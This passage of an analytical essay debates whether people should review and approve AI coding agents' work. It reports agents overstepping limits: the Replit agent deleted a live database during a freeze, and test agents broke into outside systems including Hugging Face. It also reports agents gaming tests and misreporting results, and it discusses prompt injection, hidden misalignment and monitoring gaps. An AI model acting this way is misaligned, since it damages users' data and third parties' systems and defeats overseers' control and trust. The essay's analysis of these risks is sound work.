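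Nobody has yet tested the prompt that matters most in the web shop. It would be the only prompt of the afternoon, it would say plainly that the agent is about to delete the only copies of last month's orders, and it would go to the person who would have to answer for losing them. Yan's results suggest that she would do much better than 13.6%, but that she might still approve the deletion.

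## Full autonomy: the argument for taking people out of the loop

The case for full autonomy starts from how poorly people check agents' work, but it needs more than that. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Agents produce work faster than people can check it, so checking sets the pace.
2. People check badly.
3. Tests can do the job that reading does.
4. People make mistakes too, and teams can repair most mistakes.
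5. A company that insists on checking loses to companies that don't.

If all five premises are true, keeping a person in the loop slows the work, adds little safety and puts the employer at a disadvantage, so the employer should take people out of the loop. Most people who defend one of these premises do not draw that conclusion.

### 1. Agents work faster than people can check

In most software teams, a colleague reads each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that this practice can't survive coding agents. Monperrus calls having agents write code and people review it a "dead end", because agents produce much more code while the reviewers' hours stay the same.

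Suppose the web shop's team can read 20 pull requests a day, and agents raise its output from 15 a day to 30. A queue forms and grows by ten a day. After four working weeks, 200 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits ten working days to be read. Faster agents would only lengthen the queue, because the team could still read only 20 a day.

There is little good data on how bad the review burden has become. Monperrus writes that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their hours reviewing code, and that a pull request often waits more than 24 hours for useful comments. But he takes these figures from studies published in 2018 and 2016, when people were reviewing other people's code. Review already took a lot of time before agents arrived, but the figures don't measure how much agents have added.

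More recent evidence comes mostly from companies' products. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that GitHub's assistant could now approve changes as well as comment on them. In November, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) described the pull request queue as the new constraint on software teams and reported that Anthropic had launched a set of reviewing agents to relieve it. Vendors benefit from talk of a bottleneck when they sell a fix for it, but the arithmetic makes the bottleneck plausible.

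One could accept all this and slow the agents down. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) defends a rule he calls back pressure, under which a team limits an agent's autonomy to work the team can check easily and reliably. He also cites Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who thinks the number of bad pull requests is a bigger problem than the total volume. Osmani would move much of the reading earlier, so that a person reads a two-hundred-line plan before the agent starts instead of two thousand lines of code afterwards.

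Monperrus argues that a team loses most of the benefit of its agents if it slows them to the speed of its reviewers. If it lets them run faster, the reviewers hurry and approve whatever looks right, so the team spends time on review without really getting it. He is probably right about both. But his argument only shows that people can't read every change. They could still read one in twenty, provided someone or something picks the right one.

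### 2. People check badly

The testers approving actions stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and Monperrus argues that code review is unreliable too. He cites a Microsoft study that concluded reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and another that found reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and what the author intended. He thinks agents make this worse because they can write hundreds of lines that look plausible but are subtly wrong.

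Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, explained to The Register why people get worse at approving agents' actions over time. He compared the task to answering alarms in an emergency room, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. A nurse responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms she responds to fewer, nothing bad happens, and skipping some becomes normal, until one alarm is real. Sociologists call this normalization of deviance. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to go quickly from doing a good job to an okay job to a poor one.

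Amazon's own conduct complicates his point. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after outages that internal documents had linked to AI-assisted changes. Monperrus also cites a study that found a correlation between how much of a project's code people review and how many defects turn up after release, though he points out that disciplined teams might both review more code and release fewer defects.

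The two Amazon positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Brandwine objects to repetitive checking, like that of a nurse hearing her four-hundredth alarm. That objection mostly doesn't apply to a senior engineer who occasionally reviews one risky change with time to think.

He still wants limits on agents and what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the log records that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, and whoever deployed the agent answers for any outage it causes. Amazon also uses fixed rules to prohibit destructive actions, caps each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task.

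Brandwine illustrates the need for those limits with an agent asked to upgrade a database. Even with no attacker involved, the agent can become fixated on deleting the database and creating it again. If it is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine gets much better results by telling the agent why the action is forbidden, for instance that it would disrupt a live system. He is one of the best-placed defenders of the second premise, and his version of it supports replacing approvals with limits and clear responsibility, but not giving agents unlimited access.

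### 3. Tests can replace reading

If people can't read all the code and read it poorly anyway, something else has to show that it works. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a check by a three-person team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who can access which systems. McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, set up the team in July 2025. Its two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. He calls the system around the agents a software factory.

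The process begins with a specification in ordinary language. StrongDM's *Core Philosophy* calls this the seed, which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the situations it has to handle and the constraints that matter, and the agents do the rest without further human input.

At first the agents had to pass ordinary tests, and they cheated. Code that always returns "true" passes a narrow test without doing anything useful, and an agent can also rewrite a test stored next to the code. In the web shop, a product page that listed no products would pass both a speed test and a stock test, because it would load quickly and never show a sold-out item.

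The team therefore replaced tests with scenarios. A scenario describes a user's experience from start to finish. For example, a customer searches for boots, finds two pairs in stock, buys one and receives a confirmation. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. Machine learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data during training to check whether a model has learned the task or memorised the answers.

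A language model then judges how each run through a scenario went. Much of StrongDM's software has AI inside it and may behave differently from one run to the next, so the team measures a share, which it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

Suppose the web shop has 40 scenarios and the factory runs each one 25 times. If 975 of the 1,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 97.5%. The 25 failures could be rare glitches spread over the whole shop, or they could all come from refunds, which failed every time. Under *Core Philosophy*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and stay passing, which ought to expose the broken refunds, but somebody still has to decide how many good runs count as a pass.

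The scenarios also need services to run against. Thousands of runs an hour on the real Slack or Google Drive would hit usage limits and might do harm, so the team had agents build working copies of six outside services, including Okta, which handles logins. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. As he understood it, the team gave an agent the public documentation for a service's programming interface and had it write a program that imitates the interface. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, added that he aimed for full compatibility with the most popular code libraries for connecting to the real service. The web shop could copy its payment provider in this way and let agents test declined cards and sudden failures without charging anyone.

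When a run goes badly, the results go back to the agents, which revise the code and try again. Nobody reads the code. StrongDM compares the code to the weights of a machine learning model, which people also judge by behaviour because they can't read them. The method is expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room for improvement. Willison calculated that this comes to $20,000 a month and said the approach would interest him far less at that price.

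#### Who checks the specifications

People do, and in a software factory it becomes their most important job. Hidden scenarios make cheating harder, but they can't cover a requirement nobody thought of. Suppose a customer can see a stranger's order by changing the order number in the web address, and no scenario tests for this. The agents could reach 100% satisfaction even though the shop exposes every order. An engineer reading the code might notice the missing check, but she might also miss it, since people overlooked many silent defects even with the written requirements in front of them.

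Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a related concern. A test is useful partly because the tester makes different assumptions from the builder. When the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, the builder and the tester may both overlook the same fault, however many scenarios they run. The copies of outside services have this weakness too, since an error in the public documentation could end up in the copy.

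Monperrus accepts the danger and proposes that several agents, built on different models, agree before a change goes through. StrongDM uses models from more than one company. In its published list of September 28, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 handles security review and a GPT-5.6 model coordinates quality testing. No one yet knows whether that is enough, and Monperrus lists shared blind spots among the open research questions. Another is how agents compare with people at finding planted defects in a controlled test. His paper says that agents can already meet every goal of code review, but he concedes that until someone runs that test, claims that either agents or people are better rest on indirect evidence.

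He also acknowledges the risk of prompt injection, in which someone turns an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. A stranger who submits code to a project could include a comment that persuades the reviewing agent to approve the code, whereas a human reviewer would just find the comment odd.

Teams also don't always write the tests that could replace reading the code. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu thinks agents have made it easier than ever to reach a given standard of quality, yet he runs into more bugs than he did a decade ago. That is one programmer's experience, but easier testing doesn't guarantee that teams will do it.

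#### What is lost when nobody understands the code

Osmani uses the term comprehension debt for the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. His main evidence is that Horthy ran an automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code, until a serious failure that took painstaking manual debugging to locate. The story is second-hand and concerns one team, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that tests can pass for months before the problems appear all at once. Osmani argues that this is to be expected because agents learn from quick signals such as a passing test, while bad architecture takes months or years to show.

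The Stanford essay warns that when agents' code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it, because the engineers will have stopped reading code years earlier. It puts less weight on the risk that agents' code will be worse than people's, and accepts that it may be better. It adds that if a customer asks how the software was made, auditors don't yet have a standard for judging the honest answer.

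Defenders can reasonably point to Monperrus, who expects agents to explain any file or decision on request, perhaps better than a busy colleague would. And the code may not be worth understanding if the specification is good enough for a team to regenerate the software from it. StrongDM released Attractor, the central coding agent in its factory, as three documents and no code, and advised users to have a coding agent build the program from them.

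This works less well when a business depends on the program. The web shop's engineer could have agents rebuild the shop from its specification, but if orders start vanishing, she needs to know what the running version is doing to last year's data. An agent might be able to tell her, but it might also fail to work out the problem.

#### What became of the factory

StrongDM's team published its method on February 6, 2026. A month later, the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Work on the factory seems to have continued, since StrongDM thoroughly updated its *Weather Report* (2026), the list of models it uses for each job, in late September. According to his speaker profile on the conference site Sched, McCarthy is the founder and chief executive of Diffusion,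 which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings".

The new owner added a human approval step that the original rules left out. In March, Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced a joint product with Delinea for uses that include software factories. When an agent reaches a step such as releasing code to a live system, it has to wait until a particular person approves with a physical key. That person has to be present and is accountable for the release, but doesn't have to read the code.

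StrongDM has shown that a team can work this way, but these events don't indicate how well the software held up, and McCarthy's account gives no figures for defects or outages.

One of the three founders has since taken a more moderate position than the two rules. navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026) advises readers to start with one dull, narrow job, such as updating dependencies (the outside code a program relies on). It requires proof from outside the agent, such as a bug that someone can reproduce before the change but not after it. It also says agents must be allowed to do nothing, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist tends to invent one. It favors a hybrid in which obvious work goes straight through and risky work waits for a person to review it.

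### 4. People make mistakes too

Steve Yegge, whose ranking of AI users Osmani criticised, rejects the idea that agents have lowered the standard. Brody's *We've been vibe coding since the stone age* quotes his argument that programmers have always shipped software with bugs and fixed it later. To a company, Yegge argues, the engineer was always a black box that took requests and eventually delivered something broken, which they then repaired together. In his view, the black box is now an AI, and what matters is still how good the tests are and whether customers get what they need.

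Yegge compares running many agents at once to slinging fish into barrels at a dock, where some fish fall out. Some bugs get fixed twice and some fixes get lost, but more work is always coming and the total amount done is enormous.

He is right to compare an agent that sometimes breaks the shop with engineers, who sometimes break it too. But the comparison has to include the number of changes each makes. If an agent makes half as many mistakes per change as a person but produces ten times as many changes, the team has five times as many mistakes to find and repair.

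Brody objects that one fish is much like another, while a particular outage or lost order matters to a particular customer. He also asks who is to blame when an agent takes down a live system, and cites a line from 1979 IBM training material that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

Brandwine's rule settles who is to blame for an agent's mistake, the person who deployed it, but does less to prevent the mistake. As he says, people fear losing their jobs or going to jail, and agents don't. That fear can now only make the person who sets the agent's limits more careful, and that person may be asleep when the agent makes the mistake.

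The premise therefore depends on the word "most". The web shop can withdraw a bad query within minutes of noticing it, but it can't undo the deletion of its only backups. A low average rate of mistakes matters little if that deletion is one of them.

### 5. Companies that check will lose

Brandwine says Amazon must choose between the risk of using untested software and the risk of falling behind and failing its customers. Monperrus considers the delay from review an increasingly unacceptable burden on software teams. Both suggest that even careful companies may have to take more risks to keep up.

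The speed a company gains by dropping review depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a new feature for the shop takes ten working days, with two spent deciding what to build, six coding and two reviewing. Without review it takes eight days, so the shop can deliver 25% more features in the same time. Now suppose agents cut the coding to half a day. The feature then takes four and a half days with review and two and a half without, so dropping review lets the shop deliver 80% more. The better agents get at coding, the more a company gains by not checking them, which is the strongest argument for the premise.

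Deciding what to build takes two of the remaining two and a half days, and Brody doubts that agents can speed that up much, because someone still has to talk to customers and choose. He can imagine agents making a company five or ten times faster, but not a thousand times.

Speed may also give a company less of an advantage than it used to. Willison points out that a competitor could copy a company's newest features with a few hours of agent work, so a lead won by skipping review might not last long. A defender of full autonomy could answer that a slower company would never have had the lead at all. That's fair, but both companies then end up working fast just to keep up with each other, with fewer checks than either had before.

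A company that skips checks can also lose. Horthy's team moved fast for four months and then spent a stretch debugging by hand, and Osmani warns that a team that reads none of the work may end up tearing it down. Some buyers also want proof that a person was involved, which is why Yubico and Delinea sell it. Competition pushes companies to drop checks that catch nothing, but whether it penalizes companies for keeping useful ones depends on how soon failures appear and who pays for them. If customers bear the cost a year later, the careless company may well win. That would be more a reason to change who pays, through contracts or law, than to copy the careless company.

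### Improving the process instead of inspecting each product

Morris accepts the first premise but concludes that people should stay on the loop and improve the agent's harness. Before AI, developers used to hand finished code to a separate testing team, and software improved when they began testing as they worked. Morris uses this history to argue that agents also do better when they can measure their own work than when they wait for a person to find fault.

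Next, agents take over part of the work of improving the process. After each stage, an agent reviews the results, along with data from the live system, and recommends changes. At first, people consider these one at a time. Later, the agents score each recommendation for risk, cost and benefit, and the team lets those that score well enough take effect automatically.

In the web shop, an agent might notice that three slow queries this month had the same cause and propose a check that catches it. The engineer reads one proposal instead of every future query. Her work then grows with the number of new kinds of mistake rather than the amount of code, which addresses the queue problem in the first premise.

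Morris also disagrees with StrongDM about treating code as opaque. He argues that agents, like people, understand and change well-organised code faster and get stuck less often. Untidy code therefore wastes time and money even if no person looks at it, although in principle only the program's behaviour matters.

Automatic approval is the weak point. Agents that score their own changes to the process are still grading their own work, and a bad change affects everything made afterwards. A team would notice such a change soonest in standard, frequent work, which is where Morris expects people to step back. For rare and serious mistakes, improving the process after the first one may be too late.

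### Unread code and unlimited access

The five premises are almost entirely about whether people should read and approve what agents produce. Full autonomy, as defined at the start, also gives the agent all the access its user has. A team can decide on review and access separately.

StrongDM's rules forbid reading code, but they don't require giving an agent the password to a live service. The team built its copies partly so that agents could fail without doing harm. Engineers also fairly often do the opposite, reading every line an agent writes but letting it run commands under their own login, with access to the live database.

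Yegge's experience is useful evidence here because he is so relaxed about bugs. In a July 2025 post that Willison quoted, he described giving an agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, where it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He called running agents with permission checks disabled "dangerous and stupid" for anyone unwilling to take such risks. Agents have improved greatly since then, but even at the time he could consistently accept unread code as normal and consider unlimited access reckless.

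A defender of full access can apply the first premise here too, because every limit produces requests. An agent that lacks a password, for example, has to wait for someone to supply it. These requests form another queue, and the tired person handling it will probably approve them. At Amazon, Brandwine sees employees who want powerful agents with broad access and security teams that want narrow permissions.

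A fixed limit needs hardly any attention once it is set. If an engineer decides that the agent can't delete backups, that decision still holds at three in the morning and after the fiftieth request. People check badly because checking needs constant attention, so the second premise is a reason to rely more on limits.

### Where the premises hold

The argument mostly succeeds for a script that only its author uses. Willison is happy for people to use code they haven't read in a personal tool, where a bug hurts nobody else, but considers it "grossly irresponsible" in software for other people. Even someone writing a private script has reason to keep the agent away from their email and their only copy of the family photos.

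The premises about speed, poor checking and testing also hold for routine changes that a machine can check from outside, such as a dependency update or a fix for a reproducible bug. Horthy, who regrets the four months of unread code, still runs a nightly job in which an agent fixes one known fault and opens one small pull request. Monperrus would let agents approve most such changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

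When agents write code for the core of a system that a company will maintain for years, human reviewers still can't keep up and still miss problems. But tests are a weaker substitute for reading this code, because the damage from poor design appears long after the tests pass. Companies face the strongest competitive pressure to remove human review here, and removing it may be a mistake.

For live data, payments and access to other people's accounts, the argument fails at the fourth premise, because some mistakes there can't be repaired. The first premise is also much weaker. An agent may change thousands of lines of code in a day, but it should rarely need to alter the orders table, so a person has time to decide whether it should. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, made a similar distinction when speaking to SiliconANGLE (2025) about agents that defend computer systems. He would be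 careful with a customer's live website and allow far more automation on a machine he uses only for experiments, because an error there does much less harm.

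## Limited autonomy: the argument for keeping people in charge for now

Supporters of limited autonomy agree that agents should do most of the work. But they argue that agents still fail often enough to matter, and that some failures can't be undone. They add that nobody can yet confirm that an agent will pursue what its user wants, and that someone must be accountable for the result, which an agent can't be. They conclude that people should keep the decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. Many say "for now" because agents' failure rates and people's ability to confirm what agents will pursue may both change quickly.

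### How often agents fail at paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent could replace a paid freelancer. Agents attempt real projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In a later round, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

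The best agent still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, but its score is more than sixteen times the best score from thirteen months earlier. A policy based on this score will probably need revising soon.

The index is also a poor measure of how much harm agents could do. Most failures in the first round were shoddy or unfinished work, which a client would send back. A bad video wastes time but doesn't cause damage such as deleting someone's orders. Much of the index is visual work, so it probably also understates how well agents write software.

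Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models averaged 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

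One of the October failures was more serious than an ugly chart. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A reader who didn't check how the experiment ran could easily have believed it. The web shop's agent could make a similar mistake by timing pages that failed to load and reporting that the shop was now much faster.

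Epoch's tasks involve a lot of open-ended judgement, which Hong and colleagues found models did worst at. Models did better at well-defined coding and data analysis. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. But Hong and colleagues also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have agents judge other agents.

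### How rare errors add up

Neither test measures how often an agent makes a grave error, and nobody has a good figure for that. If the rate were one in 10,000 actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would make one grave error every ten days on average, and a company with 100 such agents would average ten a day.

Someone who tried a single agent for a five-day week would have about a 60% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. This may partly explain why people disagree so much about how safe agents are. An enthusiast with one agent and a security chief with hundreds can use the same model and accurately report different experiences.

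To get down to one grave error a year, the company would need a rate of about one in 36 million actions, which is 3,650 times lower than its current rate. Better models help, but growth in their use can cancel the improvement. If errors become ten times rarer and the company runs ten times as many agents, it still has ten grave errors a day.

The calculation wrongly treats every action as equally risky. An agent that opens a file to read it can't destroy the orders table. If only one action in 1,000 could do lasting damage, a company could concentrate its attention on those few. The calculation also spreads errors evenly over time, but copies of one model may well make the same mistake in the same week, so a company could have few errors for a month and then many in one day.

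### What would have prevented the losses

The best-known case of an agent destroying data is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

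A backup saved the data, but a limit on what the agent could do would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin was supervising closely and had rightly ordered a freeze, but nothing in the program enforced it. If the agent had needed his approval to run a database command, he might have stopped the deletion, since any such command during a freeze would have been suspicious.

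His case also shows the risk of relying on an agent to say what can be undone. This time the agent's mistake was harmless, because it said the loss was permanent when it wasn't. An agent that wrongly reports that a backup exists could lead someone to approve a deletion that can't be reversed.

Anthropic's March account of auto mode mentions three incidents from the company's internal log and attributes them to overeager models. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. A person who saw the list of branches first could have caught the mistake, and any engineer with a recent copy could probably have restored them. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A backup can't undo a leak, but the engineer can cancel the token and issue a new one. In the third, an agent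 tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Withholding the database password would have prevented this even with no one supervising.

The most serious cases are from 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained access to outsiders' real computer systems without permission. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it online. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

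A backup would have been useless here, because the harm was entering somebody else's system. Having a person approve each step might not have helped much either. The people running the tests also thought the environment was closed, and a supervisor who believed the same could have approved an attack on what looked like a practice target. A working block on internet access would have stopped all four. One was supposed to be in place, but someone needed to check that it worked.

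Nobody noticed the intrusions quickly. Anthropic found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth intrusion, from January, came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four in 481 million isn't an error rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave a model no chance to reach an outside system.

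Technical limits do better than human approval in nearly all of these cases. The strongest example of people preventing a disaster predates language models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, recall that in 1980 American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before officers compared different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. Those officers had a second source of information, which an engineer reading an approval prompt usually lacks, and an overwhelming reason to check it.

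### Whether anyone can vouch for an agent

An agent can fail because it isn't skilled enough, or because it pursues something other than what its user or developer wants. Researchers call the second problem misalignment. A skilled but misaligned agent is harder to supervise than an unskilled one because its work may look good.

Bad configuration alone could explain the four intrusions, and Anthropic at first leaned toward that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it sent Congress a letter saying the best explanation was misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming weak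 operational security as well as two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took actions online that nobody had authorised. In an ordinary office, motivated reasoning might lead an agent to decide that a live database is a test copy because that conclusion would let it continue.

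OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and the company where Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI was trying to find out how capable the agents were, but METR found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

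All of these incidents happened in hacking tests. An agent told to break into things is more likely than an office assistant to break into the wrong thing, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often the web shop's agent would misbehave. They are stronger evidence that developers can't yet predict what their own agents will do, since two leading companies wrongly believed they had contained their tests.

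#### What METR made of Anthropic's assurances

AI companies try to show that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post about it, notes that the company previously rated this risk "very low".

Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little damage, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

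Anthropic bases its claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" on four weaker claims, about earlier models, deliberately hostile training experiments, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its analysis, and says models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

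METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

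The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review also concerns catastrophes, while the web shop's owner is worried about her orders. Still, if the developer, with full access to the model, can't confidently rule out misalignment, an engineer who has used the agent for a month can't either.

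Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field as a whole has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models better behaved or just better at the tests.

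Companies give new employees passwords without being able to confirm what they want, but they also limit what those employees can access. AI agents may call for more caution, because people have much less experience of how they go wrong than of how other people do. If one copy of a model is dishonest, 99 other copies might also be dishonest in the same way, which is not usually true of 100 employees.

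### Who answers for the result

Suppose the agent deletes the shop's orders and a customer loses money. The agent owns nothing, so it can't compensate the customer, and dismissing it wouldn't teach it anything. *Law-Following AI*, a proposal to design agents that obey human laws, observes that the legal system always directs its commands at human beings. Even laws that protect animals work by giving people duties. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* makes a similar point about the rules on negligence and authority.

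The worry is that everyone involved will blame someone else and nobody will take responsibility. Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) imagines a fatal crash caused by code that an AI wrote and no engineer read. The engineers didn't write the code, the AI company calls its product a tool, and the manufacturer can't explain how the software works, so nobody answers when the court asks who is responsible. Stanford Law School raises the same question about StrongDM's software factory. If an access system fails because of a subtle error in unread code, liability could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code or the company that sold the product.

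A real court would probably assign responsibility for harm caused by an agent. Companies already answer for products that no single employee understands, and blaming the agent may not protect them. According to TinyFish, a California law, AB 316, means that autonomous operation isn't a defence. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

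In practice, it is unclear who pays when the software fails, and how much. Stanford Law School notes that software still comes with the same "as is" terms as when people wrote and reviewed every line. A vendor that trusted its software factory could offer a warranty based on how well the software did in its hidden scenarios, but none has. Insurers have no category for software that nobody reviewed, and investors would see the warranty as a liability taken on voluntarily. Until that changes, the web shop's contract might well leave it with most of the loss.

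Even so, holding someone responsible for an agent's actions doesn't necessarily require a person to decide on each one. Under the rule that Eric Brandwine described at Amazon, whoever deploys an agent is responsible for the outages it causes, but no one has to approve its individual actions. Parents and employers are also responsible for many things they didn't personally decide.

The responsible person needs enough control to make the blame fair. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) approaches this through principal-agent economics, which studies what happens when one person acts for another who can't see everything they do. Employers use incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts that these will work well on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions in ways that people can't interpret.

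The shop's owner can't deter her agent with threats or keep up with its work, but she can control what it has access to. If she is responsible for the orders table, she has good reason to keep the power to change it for herself. A rule that held her responsible without giving her that choice would only provide someone to blame.

### Does risk rise with the control people give up?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that the risk to people increases as users cede more control to an agent. To reach this conclusion, they collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and drew from them 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then considered how shifting control from people to the model would affect each value.

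They judged that risk grows with autonomy for nine of the values, including safety, security and privacy. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. On accuracy, they reason that when a model only writes text, an error produces a wrong sentence. If the model chooses tools, the same error can lead it to the wrong tool, and if it also decides what to do next, one error can lead to another. On security, they argue that a developer can block dangerous routes as long as people wrote the code the agent runs, but an agent that writes and runs its own code could open a breach the developer did not foresee.

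The paper gives a plausible analysis of how things could go wrong, but it doesn't measure the risk. It has no error rates and no comparison between agents at different levels of autonomy, so it can't show how steeply risk rises with autonomy or whether it always does. The paper also reports no clear benefit in fully autonomous agents, although it says agents become more helpful at each level. This may mean that an agent one level down could provide nearly all of the benefit, but the paper would have to show that.

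The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much control matters:

grave errors that get through = actions × error rate × share that nobody stops

If 100 agents make ten grave errors a day, a person who catches them at the same rate as Anthropic's hired testers (13.6%) would miss 8.6. Without that person, all ten would get through, which is only slightly worse. Replacing the person with the automated reviewer, which blocked 89%, would give up human control but remove most of the risk, leaving 1.1 errors a day. The catch rates from Anthropic's experiment would have to be very wrong for the person to be safer than the automated reviewer.

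The harm each error can do matters at least as much. A mistake in a product description takes the shop a few minutes to fix, but losing a month's orders could close it. An unsupervised agent that can only edit descriptions is much safer than one that asks before every command but has the password to the live database and the backups. Mitchell and colleagues say that the balance of risk and benefit depends partly on the tasks and on how people are involved, but they leave this out of their headline claim.

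Their best reply would be that average performance is the wrong measure. An automated reviewer can do better than a tired engineer on ordinary days and still leave nobody able to intervene when it fails. They end the paper by insisting on people's ability to say "no". This is a good argument for keeping an off-switch and someone who knows when to use it, but a weaker one for making that person approve routine commands.

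### Which decisions people should keep

People can make grave decisions badly, so the gravity of a decision isn't enough reason to leave it to a person. The argument also has to assume that human involvement improves the decision. The approval experiments are a serious problem for that assumption if involvement means answering a prompt.

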